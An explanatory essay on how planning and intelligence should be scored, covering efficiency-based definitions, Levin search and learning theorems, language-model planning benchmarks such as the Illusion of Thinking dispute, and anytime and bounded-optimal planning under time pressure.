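Yudkowsky's later essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* cites similar, older definitions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space. Exhaustive search on 15 blocks does not count as intelligence under the second definition because it is very slow.

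Readers raised several objections to these proposals. One, from the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, is that the score doesn't need to be divided by anything, because a system that spends all its time calculating and never achieves anything already scores zero. This works if the time available is fixed. But our program is guaranteed to solve ten blocks in ten minutes and 15 in ten years, so it has a different score for each limit. The score then depends on the machine and the deadline as well as the program, so it is a poor measure of the method alone.

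In *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, a later discussion of the first essay, a reader considers measuring bits per second but objects that the score would be proportional to the computer's speed. Running a desk calculator a billion times faster, the reader argues, would not make it intelligent. The blocks world supports this objection. A computer a thousand times faster would raise the program's bits per second on a given task a thousandfold, but the number of blocks it could handle in half an hour would rise only from 11 to 13. Counting the arrangements examined avoids the problem because that number is the same on every computer.

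According to a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, something is a resource only if one could have used it for another purpose. A delivery company whose computer would otherwise sit idle overnight loses little by letting an exhaustive search run until morning. This is a good reason not to choose which planner to buy by a single ratio. The ratio also treats twice the result from twice the resources as equally good, which may be wrong for someone who needs a plan for 15 blocks and can't use one for ten. Despite both problems, the ratio can still show how much knowledge of the task a method contains.

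Checkers programs can now play perfectly from the starting position. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* concludes that playing checkers requires no optimisation power, because a program can do it as mechanically as water runs downhill. This doesn't follow from the measure, since a win is as small a target as before. A program that looks up its moves seems extremely efficient only if we ignore the earlier search that found them.

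### Learning as saved time

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, develop a mathematical theory of the connection between knowledge and efficiency. They assume that every task has a verifier, a program that can check any proposed solution. A system that tries one candidate after another will then always succeed eventually, so the difficulty is speed rather than accuracy.

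The theory builds on a result that the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff obtained decades ago. They showed that a single universal solver U can compete with the best specialised solver A for any such task:

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x).

T_U(x) and T_A(x) are the times the two solvers need, and ℓ(A) is the length of A's description in bits. Roughly speaking, the universal solver runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs. Each additional bit of length halves a program's share of the running time. The best program gets a share of 1/2^ℓ(A), so it finishes after 2^ℓ(A) times its normal running time.

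This is still brute force, but it tries out methods instead of plans. If a 20-bit program solves a task in a millisecond, the universal solver needs at most 17 minutes. For a 100-bit program, the length of about 12 characters of text, the limit is about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. But this slowdown factor doesn't grow with the size of the task. If 100 bits were (optimistically) enough to describe the simple blocks-world method, the universal solver would overtake the search through all arrangements at around 30 blocks, though neither would finish within the age of the universe.

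Solomonoff realised that experience can reduce the factor. A system that has solved related tasks can describe a new method more briefly by reusing parts of old ones, and each bit it saves halves the time. Achille and Soatto develop this idea in four theorems, which the version published in a journal, Achille and Soatto (2026), retains:

- The largest possible speed-up from training on data D satisfies log(speed-up) = I(h : D), where I(h : D) is the algorithmic information that the data share with the solution h. Roughly, this is the number of bits by which knowing the data shortens the description of the solution. Ten shared bits allow a speed-up of about a thousand.
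- The speed-up also satisfies log(speed-up) ≤ K(q), where K(q) is the length of the shortest program for the process q that generates the data and the tasks. If 40 bits describe the whole process, training can't make the solver more than about a trillion times faster.
- After training on n tokens, log(speed-up) = T^β − βT/n^(1−β), where T is the length of the reasoning that solves the task and β is a number between 0 and 1. This assumes that the information shared by two long texts grows as a power of their length.
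- Without a penalty for time, a system can achieve the best possible results by brute force and learn nothing. A system that minimises time must learn at least log(speed-up) bits from its data.

Suppose the reasoning takes 10,000 tokens and β is 0.5. The formula in the third theorem then gives 50 bits after training on 10,000 tokens and 95 bits after a million, and it never exceeds 100. More training data continues to help, but by less and less.

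The fourth theorem is the most relevant to exhaustive search. Achille and Soatto warn that models with ever more computation could become "savants", which solve tasks by brute force without acquiring strategies they could use elsewhere. Accuracy might then rise with model size while the model relies less and less on what it has learned, and a graph of accuracy against size wouldn't show this. They propose measuring success per unit of time or computation instead. Their warning concerns the limit of unlimited resources. They don't claim that present models have become savants, and they think the observed trends suggest that models learn nearly as well as possible.

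Published test results also suggest that language models don't solve large planning tasks by exhaustive search. Gemini 3.1 Pro could write at most 65,536 tokens per task. Eight blocks can be arranged in 394,353 ways, too many for it to list even at one token each, yet it solved tasks with many more blocks. It also used more reasoning tokens on tasks with random names, as one would expect if the knowledge that familiar names evoke mainly saves time.

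The theory has two limits for planning. First, it assumes that a system can check its answers. A validator makes this possible for satisficing planning, but the assumption is much less realistic for optimal planning. Second, the theorems concern what a system learns from data, while the knowledge in a classical planner comes mostly from its programmers. Fast Downward is fast because people found good ways to calculate heuristics, so its speed is evidence that it contains useful knowledge, but not that it acquired this knowledge itself.

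### Is there a line between searching and planning?

Requiring a planner to do something other than search would exclude most classical planners, since they rely on search algorithms such as A*. If its heuristic returns zero for every state, A* examines states in order of their cost from the start. It goes straight to the goal when given a perfect heuristic and suitable tie-breaking. Real heuristics fall between these extremes, and no particular level of accuracy separates search from planning.

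Exhaustive methods also differ in how much work they do. In the twelve-city delivery task, a program that uses no heuristic but records the states it has visited does far less work than one that lists every sequence of actions.

For some tasks, there may be no better method than exhaustive search. Bäckström and Jonsson show that many classes of planning task fall into one of two groups. A planner can solve tasks in the first group in polynomial time, which grows fairly slowly with their size. For the second group, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever method the planner uses. This result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used but unproven conjecture that a certain logic problem can't be solved much faster than in exponential time. A small change can move tasks from one group to the other. For three classes, Bäckström and Jonsson found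 that optimal planning no longer needs exponential time if the number of actions grows more slowly than the number of variables.

For the hard classes, even the best possible planner would have an exponential worst case, so planning ability can't simply require that computation time grow slowly. Comparing a system with the best known method for the same tasks is more informative. By that standard, exhaustive search does very badly in the blocks world when any valid plan will do, because a simple method exists for finding one. In a class with no shortcut, exhaustive search might do about as well as anything can, although many tasks in such a class are easy for a planner with a good heuristic.

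Which search method is efficient also depends on whether time or memory is scarcer. Researchers usually avoid depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions as far as it can before backing up to try another, because it can waste a lot of time. Bäckström and Jonsson found that it is sometimes a sensible choice when memory is very limited. For some simple classes of task, it needs only a polynomial amount of memory, while faster methods usually need an exponential amount.

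The complaints about exhaustive search also combine two problems. The first is that the search has no time limit, so a program may be said to solve a 20-block problem even if it would take ten million years. The second is that the search is inefficient. It solves a ten-block problem within a minute, well inside a 30-minute limit, but it examines millions of arrangements where another method needs 20 moves. A time limit solves only the first problem. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe are mainly concerned with the first problem, and Yudkowsky with the second.

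### Where the answer affects a ranking

The dispute is partly about how to use the word "intelligence". Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition, but they say that a key goal of artificial intelligence is to achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. Yudkowsky calls a very similar ratio "intelligence". Reporting both a system's results and the computation it used gives each side the measurement it needs, so the disagreement matters in practice when a test must produce a single score.

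A hypothetical test has three blocks-world tasks, with 5, 10 and 15 blocks. The table shows how many of them each method is certain to solve if it checks a million arrangements per second.

| What counts as success | Exhaustive search | Simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid plan, no time limit | 3 | 3 |
| A shortest plan, no time limit | 3 | 0 |
| Any valid plan within 30 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Any valid plan within one second | 1 | 3 |

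Whether exhaustive search ties, wins or loses depends on the rule and the choice of tasks, not on whether we call it planning. Suppose the tester adds two sliding puzzles on a 3-by-3 board. Each has 181,440 reachable states, so exhaustive search solves both in well under a second, while the simple method for blocks does not apply to them. With a 30-minute limit, exhaustive search now solves four tasks and the simple method three. With a one-second limit, the two methods tie.

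The label does more harm when people use a score to predict what a system will do next. Someone who hears that a program solved every task with up to ten blocks might expect it to manage 15 with a little more time. The simple method could do that, but exhaustive search would need far more time. Testing several sizes and recording how much work each one took would reveal the difference long before either method failed.

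The organisers of the 2023 planning competition ran a blind search themselves as a baseline outside the ranking, so they did not have to decide whether it counts as planning. It beat half of the entrants. Leaving it out because it isn't really planning would not have changed any entrant's score, but nobody would have noticed this result.

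## Do language models plan better when they are given more computation?

Language models usually plan better with more computation, but the gain depends on the model, the task and how the model uses the extra computation. In some tests, longer reasoning doesn't help or even makes results worse. The best-known dispute began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely at puzzles above a certain size, even with most of their available computation unused.

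### Three ways to spend more computation

A model can write a longer chain of reasoning tokens before it answers. It writes them one after another, so a longer chain also delays the answer.

A model can also make many attempts, and a program can then select one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.2, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one valid plan, and ten give 89%. A validator can then pick out a valid plan. Without a validator, developers often take the most common answer. That method works better for questions with one right answer than for planning tasks, where two valid plans may differ in some harmless detail and so count as different answers.

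The remaining way to use more computation is to search over partial answers. A program prompts the model for several possible next steps, has it rate how promising they are, and continues only from the promising ones. In the delivery example, it might keep "drive to Lyon" and drop the drives to the ten other cities. The model serves as the heuristic, so if it rates a good step poorly, the program may discard the only partial answer that leads to a good plan.

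*DIRECT* (Dao, Ganai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which extra computation let a model outperform one 14 times as large. It also cites studies in which longer chains of reasoning soon stopped helping or did harm.

### The curve of success against budget

Researchers can measure the effect of extra computation by plotting the share of tasks a system solves against its budget. For each budget b, the curve gives s(b), the share solved with at most b seconds, tokens or attempts. Coverage in the planning competition, expressed as a share of the tasks, is the point on this curve at b = 30 minutes.

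Systems with the same success rate at one level of computation can improve by very different amounts when given more. Suppose two models each solve 20% of the tasks at the first attempt. One has a 20% chance on every task, so ten attempts raise its success rate to 89%. The other has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Ten attempts raise its success rate to just under 50%, and further attempts can't raise it above 50%.

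If the tester lets a single run continue and records when a valid plan first appears, the number of tasks solved can't fall as time increases, since a task solved within one minute is also solved within two. It can fall if the tester sets the amount of reasoning in advance, because each setting requires a new run and a longer chain of reasoning leaves more room for mistakes.

*BeyondBench* (2025) tests models on reasoning tasks at three levels of difficulty and measures their accuracy at six settings, from 0% to 100% of the reasoning budget. On the hard tasks, the small model GPT-5-nano gained 42 percentage points between the lowest setting and the highest. OpenAI's o3 gained at most 4 points at any level. The paper concludes that extended reasoning mainly helps models with weaker basic abilities. However, o3 was already close to the maximum score with minimal reasoning, so it had little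 room to improve on these tasks.

To test whether more computation helps, researchers have to change the computation budget while keeping the task the same, as they did when they gave the Sokoban network extra steps before its first move. Comparing long and short answers from ordinary use can mislead, because models tend to write more on tasks that are difficult for them, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when the names were random. Long answers may therefore fail more often than short ones even if the extra reasoning helps.

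### Two abilities that respond differently

A single planning score can hide differences in how extra computation affects each ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters, on ACPBench-Hard, which has eight kinds of questions about planning tasks and 130 questions of each kind. It compared answering directly, reasoning step by step, and searching with notes. For the search, a model kept files of states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and possible answers.

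To analyse the results, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer depends on the difference between the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its probability of answering correctly is 50%. The version that best fitted the data, after a penalty for its extra parameters, gives each model two abilities and multiplies the two resulting probabilities, so being good at one part of a question can't make up for being poor at the other. A model with a 90% chance on one part and a 20% chance on the other answers correctly 18% of the time.

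Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning concerns single steps, such as whether an action is applicable or which state follows it. An example is whether the truck can load the package in Lyon while the truck is in Paris. Structural enumeration concerns everything that could happen from a given state, such as which facts can ever become true and which must become true in every plan. In the delivery example, every plan must put the package in the truck at some point.

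In the Qwen3.5 models, step-by-step reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 on the formula's scale, enough to turn a 50% chance into 86%. It lowered structural enumeration by 0.39, which turns 50% into 40%. Compared with answering directly, searching with notes raised operational reasoning by 1.97 and lowered structural enumeration by 1.19. Larger models were much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration.

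The researchers then gave the largest Qwen3.5 model two kinds of help. In one test, the model wrote a program to search the states, and an ordinary computer ran it. In the other, the model received the complete results of such a search.

| Question about | Step-by-step reasoning | Program written by the model | Search results supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a plan works | 93.1% | 55.4% | 94.6% |
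| The next state | 76.2% | 13.1% | 74.6% |
| Reachable facts | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% |
| Facts every plan must make true | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% |
| Reachable actions | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

The supplied results clearly helped with reachable facts, so the model could use an enumeration that it could not reliably produce. On most questions, the model did worse when it wrote its own programs than when it reasoned, mainly because it described the task incorrectly and the programs searched the wrong states. In all 325 cases where the program's enumeration was correct, the final answer was also correct. Computation on an ordinary computer therefore helps the model only if it can first describe the problem correctly.

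The evidence for two abilities is modest. Adding the second one raised the share of held-out answers that the statistical model predicted correctly from 84.7% to 86.1%. The three conditions differ in instructions and examples as well as computation, so comparing them gives only a very rough measure of computation's effect. Huang and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, which may behave differently. A model that is weak at structural enumeration may still find a valid plan, since that doesn't require listing every reachable state. The weakness would matter more for proving that a task is impossible or that no shorter plan exists.

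### When a quick answer is good enough

Robotics researchers have studied whether long reasoning is worth the delay, because a robot that waits two minutes before each group of movements is of little use in a kitchen. Dao and colleagues tested models that take a picture of a scene as input and break an instruction, such as tidying a shelf, into skills the robot can perform. They compared versions of the same or similar models with and without extended reasoning.

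| Model | Score, little or no reasoning | Time | Score, extended reasoning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 31.6% | 1.9 s | 48.3% | 120.8 s |
| GLM-4.6 | 27.2% | 2.1 s | 46.1% | 24.1 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.2% | 1.9 s | 64.2% | 15.9 s |
| Gemini-ER 1.6 | 62.9% | 2.3 s | 62.6% | 7.0 s |

Extended reasoning raised the Qwen model's score by almost 17 points on average. On 44% of the tasks, however, the version without extended reasoning scored at least as well and took less than 2% of the time. The 44% applies only to this pair of models and includes ties, in which both versions may have done badly.

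Only some tasks need the extra reasoning, so Dao and colleagues trained a small program, DIRECT, to choose a version for each task based on the scene and the instruction. With the Qwen pair, DIRECT scored 47.5% in 82 seconds on average, which was about a third less time than the slower version took and less than a percentage point below its score. With Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 64.8% in 8.5 seconds, slightly higher than either version alone.

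Mendez-Mendez (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, tested harder problems, in which a robot needs both a sequence of actions and exact positions for itself and the objects. The problems were written in PDDLStream, an extension of PDDL with procedures that generate positions and paths. Sixteen planners used a language model to propose the actions, the positions or both. An engineered system checked each proposal and reported errors back until it had a valid plan or 300 seconds had passed.

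The version with extended reasoning was significantly better than the version without it in only 3 of 132 comparisons. In the other 129, it was either significantly worse or statistically indistinguishable. With 50 trials per experiment and a strict correction for the number of comparisons, only fairly large differences counted as significant. Still, the result is consistent with the advantage of making many quick attempts. Suppose a quick attempt takes 5 seconds and succeeds 10% of the time, while a long one takes 100 seconds and succeeds 60% of the time. In 300 seconds, 60 quick attempts have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one valid plan, compared with 93.6% for three long ones.

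On a harder task, the long attempts could do better than the quick ones. If the chance of success fell to 1% for a quick attempt and 30% for a long one, the same calculation would give 45% for the quick attempts together and 66% for the long ones. Most failures in the study were time-outs, so a longer limit might also have changed the ranking. The engineered planners without a language model were never significantly worse than the best system in any domain, and they were much faster.

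Computation time in seconds is a poor guide when comparing different models. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine language models 93 tasks from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 23.7% | 15 s |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | 35.5% | 22 s |
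| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 58.1% | 29 s |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking | 63.4% | 113 s |
| o1 | 63.4% | 141 s |

The slowest of the nine, a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, took 160 seconds per plan but was not among the two most successful. Within each pair, the reasoning version did better. Gemini's solved 11 more tasks and took 7 seconds longer per plan, while Claude's solved 5 more and took 84 seconds longer. The models ran on different companies' hardware, so these times don't measure the same amount of computation. The Gemini models also failed to produce some plans because of their output limits, and each missing plan counted as a wrong one.

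### One budget for several tasks

Planning tests usually give every task its own budget, but a delivery company might have one hour of computing time for twenty routes. A model would then have to decide which routes to spend more time on. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this skill with mathematics and coding exams. The main exams had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, each with a stated number of points, and a single token budget for all the reasoning. The models could skip questions and work in any order.

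The seven models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. They spent fewer tokens on later questions, and the correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received strengthened from −0.17 with 5 questions to −0.48 with 20. The number of points a question was worth had little relation to the tokens it received, with correlations between 0 and 0.11. The five models that the researchers ran themselves made a serious attempt at 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. When the prompt asked for a plan for dividing the budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but still didn't favour questions worth more points.

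Skipping questions can be sensible when tokens are scarce, so low coverage alone would not be a mistake. Stronger evidence of a mistake is that models hardly changed their behavior when the questions' point values or order changed. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with PDDL tasks. If models behave the same way there, they may fail the twentieth task more because of its place in the list than because of its difficulty.

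### The Illusion of Thinking

Puzzles that come in many sizes let researchers vary difficulty and computation separately. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four such puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* to test reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 samples per model at each size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked each move, and any valid solution counted.

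In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The fourth puzzle is a blocks world with three stacks.

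| Puzzle | Length of a shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | around 7 to 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping, n checkers per colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | around 4 per colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | 11 moves for 3 pairs | around 3 pairs |
| Blocks world, n blocks | grows roughly in line with n | by 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

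Shojaee and colleagues also compared reasoning models with ordinary versions that were given enough attempts to use the same number of tokens. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Neither solved any large puzzles at any budget tested.

The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles got larger, but near the point where accuracy collapsed, they began to use fewer, although they had plenty left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current reasoning models have a fundamental limit that more test-time computation doesn't remove.

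### Did the models run out of space?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus, attributes the results to the design of the experiment. One objection is that the full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle doesn't fit into the output. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen assumes that each move takes ten tokens.

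| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

The list of moves exceeds the output limit between 12 and 13 disks, but accuracy collapsed well before that. At 8 disks, a model could write the entire list 25 times within its token limit. Reasoning also uses tokens, but the models mostly stayed far below their limits. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply assumed that a model repeats the growing list of moves after every step, which would fill the output between 6 and 7 disks, close to the actual collapse. Lawsen corrected the estimate after commenters pointed out that models don't do this.

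Lawsen now suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In one replication posted on social media, a model broke off "to avoid making this too long". This misjudgment may explain lists that end too soon, and perhaps some of the fall in reasoning tokens, but it doesn't explain illegal moves. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks. They also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the limit would have prevented a complete answer.

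Another explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes the 31 moves for 5 disks with probability 0.99³¹, or 73%. That falls to 28% with 7 disks, 8% with 8 disks and 0.003% with 10 disks. The rate of complete solutions can therefore collapse even if the model is equally reliable at every move. The real results don't fit a constant error rate exactly, since Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks and sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

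Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the errors came from randomness in how a model picks its tokens. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, and it failed slightly sooner, at 8 disks instead of 9. This rules out random choice as the main cause of the errors, but the most probable token can also be wrong.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

The Tower of Hanoi can be solved with a simple recipe: every other move takes the smallest disk one peg further in the same direction, and the rules allow only one move in between. Lawsen therefore argues that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty. In a small test, several models wrote a short program for 15 disks with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Listing the moves would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen admits that the test had too few trials for firm statistics. The program is also a standard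 exercise that the models have probably seen in training, so writing it is weak evidence of planning.

Shojaee and colleagues object to allowing programs because they want to know whether a model can carry out the steps itself. When they included a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that the models struggled to carry out a long procedure correctly, not to find one. The puzzle is therefore a better test of reliability than of the ability to find a plan.

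They report the same result for Checker Jumping, but that evidence is weaker because the algorithm they supplied is a search procedure, which tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck. The model still had to find the solution, and following the algorithm by hand could take far more steps than the solution itself.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses the paper as evidence against language models and notes that a program solved the Tower of Hanoi in 1957. He concedes that many people also make mistakes with 8 disks. Someone who makes these mistakes may still be able to plan a holiday, so failure on this puzzle has to be weighed against other evidence, for both people and models.

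### Impossible puzzles and later reruns

The reply's most serious objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original experiment counted every failure on these puzzles against the models. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the unsolvable puzzles. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. The correction therefore removes invalid data but does not explain the early failures.

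Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ten trials for each size. They used only solvable River Crossing puzzles. With a boat that holds four, the model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. Difficulty therefore depended more on how few good moves the puzzle allows than on its size.

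In a Tower of Hanoi test, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, starting each time from the position reached so far. No answer had to be long, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from 4 disks onwards and often moved back and forth without making progress, while still using many tokens. The output limit can't explain these failures, but accumulated errors could, because the same number of moves still had to be right.

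*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reran the Tower of Hanoi with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models. When answering in a single response, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 reached their limit at roughly 7 or 8 disks, and no answer was cut off. The early collapse is therefore repeatable for models of that generation, but its cause is still unresolved.

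### What a failure at one budget shows

If a system fails within 64,000 tokens or 30 minutes, this shows only that the system, with this prompt and method, didn't solve the task within that limit. The exhaustive blocks-world program, for instance, may fail on 12 blocks in 30 minutes but would certainly succeed with enough time. A failure is especially uninformative if the system was still working when it reached the limit or if the answer was too long to fit within it. If the task has no solution and the tester accepts only a plan, a failure provides no evidence about planning ability.

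When a model fails with most of its budget unused, raising the limit alone probably won't help, but using more computation for repeated attempts might. Even 25 failures in 25 attempts don't prove that success is impossible, since a model with an 11% chance of success per attempt would fail all 25 about one time in twenty. With 50 independent attempts and a validator to check the plans, the same model would almost certainly find a valid one.

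The most convincing evidence of a limit is performance that stays flat as the computation budget grows, on tasks that have a solution and with enough room left for the answer. Shojaee and colleagues found this for their largest puzzles, but only with the models and budgets they tested. The 1,729-step Miconic plan by GPT-5, a newer model, is longer than the shortest solution to the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 can solve the Tower of Hanoi, but it shows that language models have no general limit of about a hundred moves per plan.

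## How should planning be scored when the world does not wait?

In most of the tests described so far, the task stays the same however long the system takes to answer, but many real tasks change in the meantime. A plan to catch a noon train is worthless at 12:01, and a road may close while the planner is still computing. For such tasks, a fair score depends on what the system has achieved by the time it acts. Scoring this way can reverse a ranking. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on six types of video game. GPT-6.1-sol, which needed about 19 seconds per response, beat Jev, which needed half a second, in five of the six when the game paused for each response. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

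### How delay can reduce a plan's value

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes three ways an action's value can depend on its timing. With a fixed deadline, the action is worth the same at any moment before the deadline and nothing afterwards. With a fixed time cost, each second of delay lowers the action's value by the same amount, as when a taxi waits with its meter running. With a stochastic deadline, the agent knows only how likely the deadline is to come at each moment. The paper's main example is a machine that has to read the address on a letter and choose a bin before the next letter arrives.

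Unlike the planning competition's time limits and agile rule, these deadlines and costs come from the task itself.

The best method depends on the kind of time pressure. In another of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce recommendations worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is fixed at ten seconds, the agent should run the third procedure, for a value of 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment within the ten seconds, the third procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, for an expected value of 0.21. Running all three from fastest to slowest has an expected value of 0.25, as does running only the second.

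### Anytime algorithms and the value of thinking longer

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can be stopped at any moment and returns the best answer found so far. They wanted planners to find the best answer they could in the time available, not just to guarantee that running time grows only moderately with the size of a task. LAMA, the competition's baseline, works this way, first finding a plan and then looking for lower-cost ones.

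A performance profile is a curve Q(t) that gives the expected quality of an anytime algorithm's answer after t seconds. Researchers can estimate the curve by running the algorithm on many sample tasks. Shlomo Zilberstein's 1996 survey of anytime algorithms explains how a system can use these profiles to decide how long to compute.

Some procedures, known as contract algorithms, must be given their time limit in advance and may produce no answer if stopped early. A language model with a preset reasoning budget is similar. One can still get an answer at any moment by running such a procedure repeatedly with doubling limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. If the interruption comes just before 15 seconds have passed, the 8-second run is unfinished, but the result of the 4-second run is available. In the worst case, the answer is about as good as one from a single run given a quarter of the total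 time.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule for when to stop in their work on limited rationality, published in 1991. The value of a further computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the delay. If each second costs c, the value of computing for another d seconds is

Q(t + d) − Q(t) − c · d.

An agent should keep computing as long as some further computation would help more than the delay would hurt. *Computational Limits*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates this with an agent whose answer improves in jumps while the penalty for waiting rises steadily. The agent does best by acting after about 2.5 units of time. If it waits longer than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess.

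Looking only one second ahead can be a mistake. Suppose a planner has no plan for nine seconds and finds a perfect one, worth 1, in the tenth. An agent that looks only one second ahead stops immediately, because the first second brings no improvement. With c = 0.05, ten seconds of planning subtract only 0.5 from the score, so it should have continued. This is common in classical planning because an unfinished plan is usually worth nothing. An agent also rarely knows its own curve exactly, and the time it spends deciding whether to think further adds to the delay.

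### Two planners and two prices of time

Suppose planner A is quick but limited, and planner B is slow but better in the long run. After t seconds, the quality of their plans is

- A: 0.6(1 − e^(−2t));
- B: 0.9(1 − e^(−0.5t)).

A's plans never exceed a quality of 0.6, while B's approach 0.9. Each second of planning lowers the score by c, so the net score after t seconds is the quality minus ct. The best time to stop is when quality is rising at rate c. For A, that is when 1.2e^(−2t) = c, or t = ½ ln(1.2/c). For B, it is when 0.45e^(−0.5t) = c, or t = 2 ln(0.45/c).

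| Cost per second | Planner | Best stopping time | Quality | Cost of the time | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | 1.59 s | 0.575 | 0.079 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | B | 4.39 s | 0.800 | 0.220 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | A | 0.90 s | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | B | 1.62 s | 0.500 | 0.324 | 0.18 |

Which planner is better depends on how time is scored. B is better if the penalty for time is below about 0.086 per second, and A is better above that. With a fixed deadline instead, A is better if the deadline comes within 2.14 seconds, and B is better if it comes later.

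The ranking also depends on the computer's speed. With a penalty of 0.1 per second, A beats B by 0.43 to 0.40. On a machine twice as fast, each planner does the same work in half the time. This has the same effect as halving the penalty to 0.05, so B wins by 0.58 to 0.50.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard of rational behaviour that a real machine could meet. A perfectly rational agent would take the best action at every instant, but no machine can calculate that action quickly enough in any interesting environment. Much of artificial intelligence research had settled for a weaker standard, in which a program eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started thinking. Exhaustive search meets this standard, and so does a chess program that finds the right move but loses on time because it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

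A third option is to choose the best sequence of computations for each decision. But making this choice also takes time and can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore evaluate whole programs instead of single actions or computations. A program is bounded-optimal if it solves

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run.

Here V is the expected value of what happens when program l runs on machine M in the environments E. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected result in tournament chess, even if it sometimes chooses a poor move. The definition covers only programs that the machine can run, so the standard it sets is always achievable.

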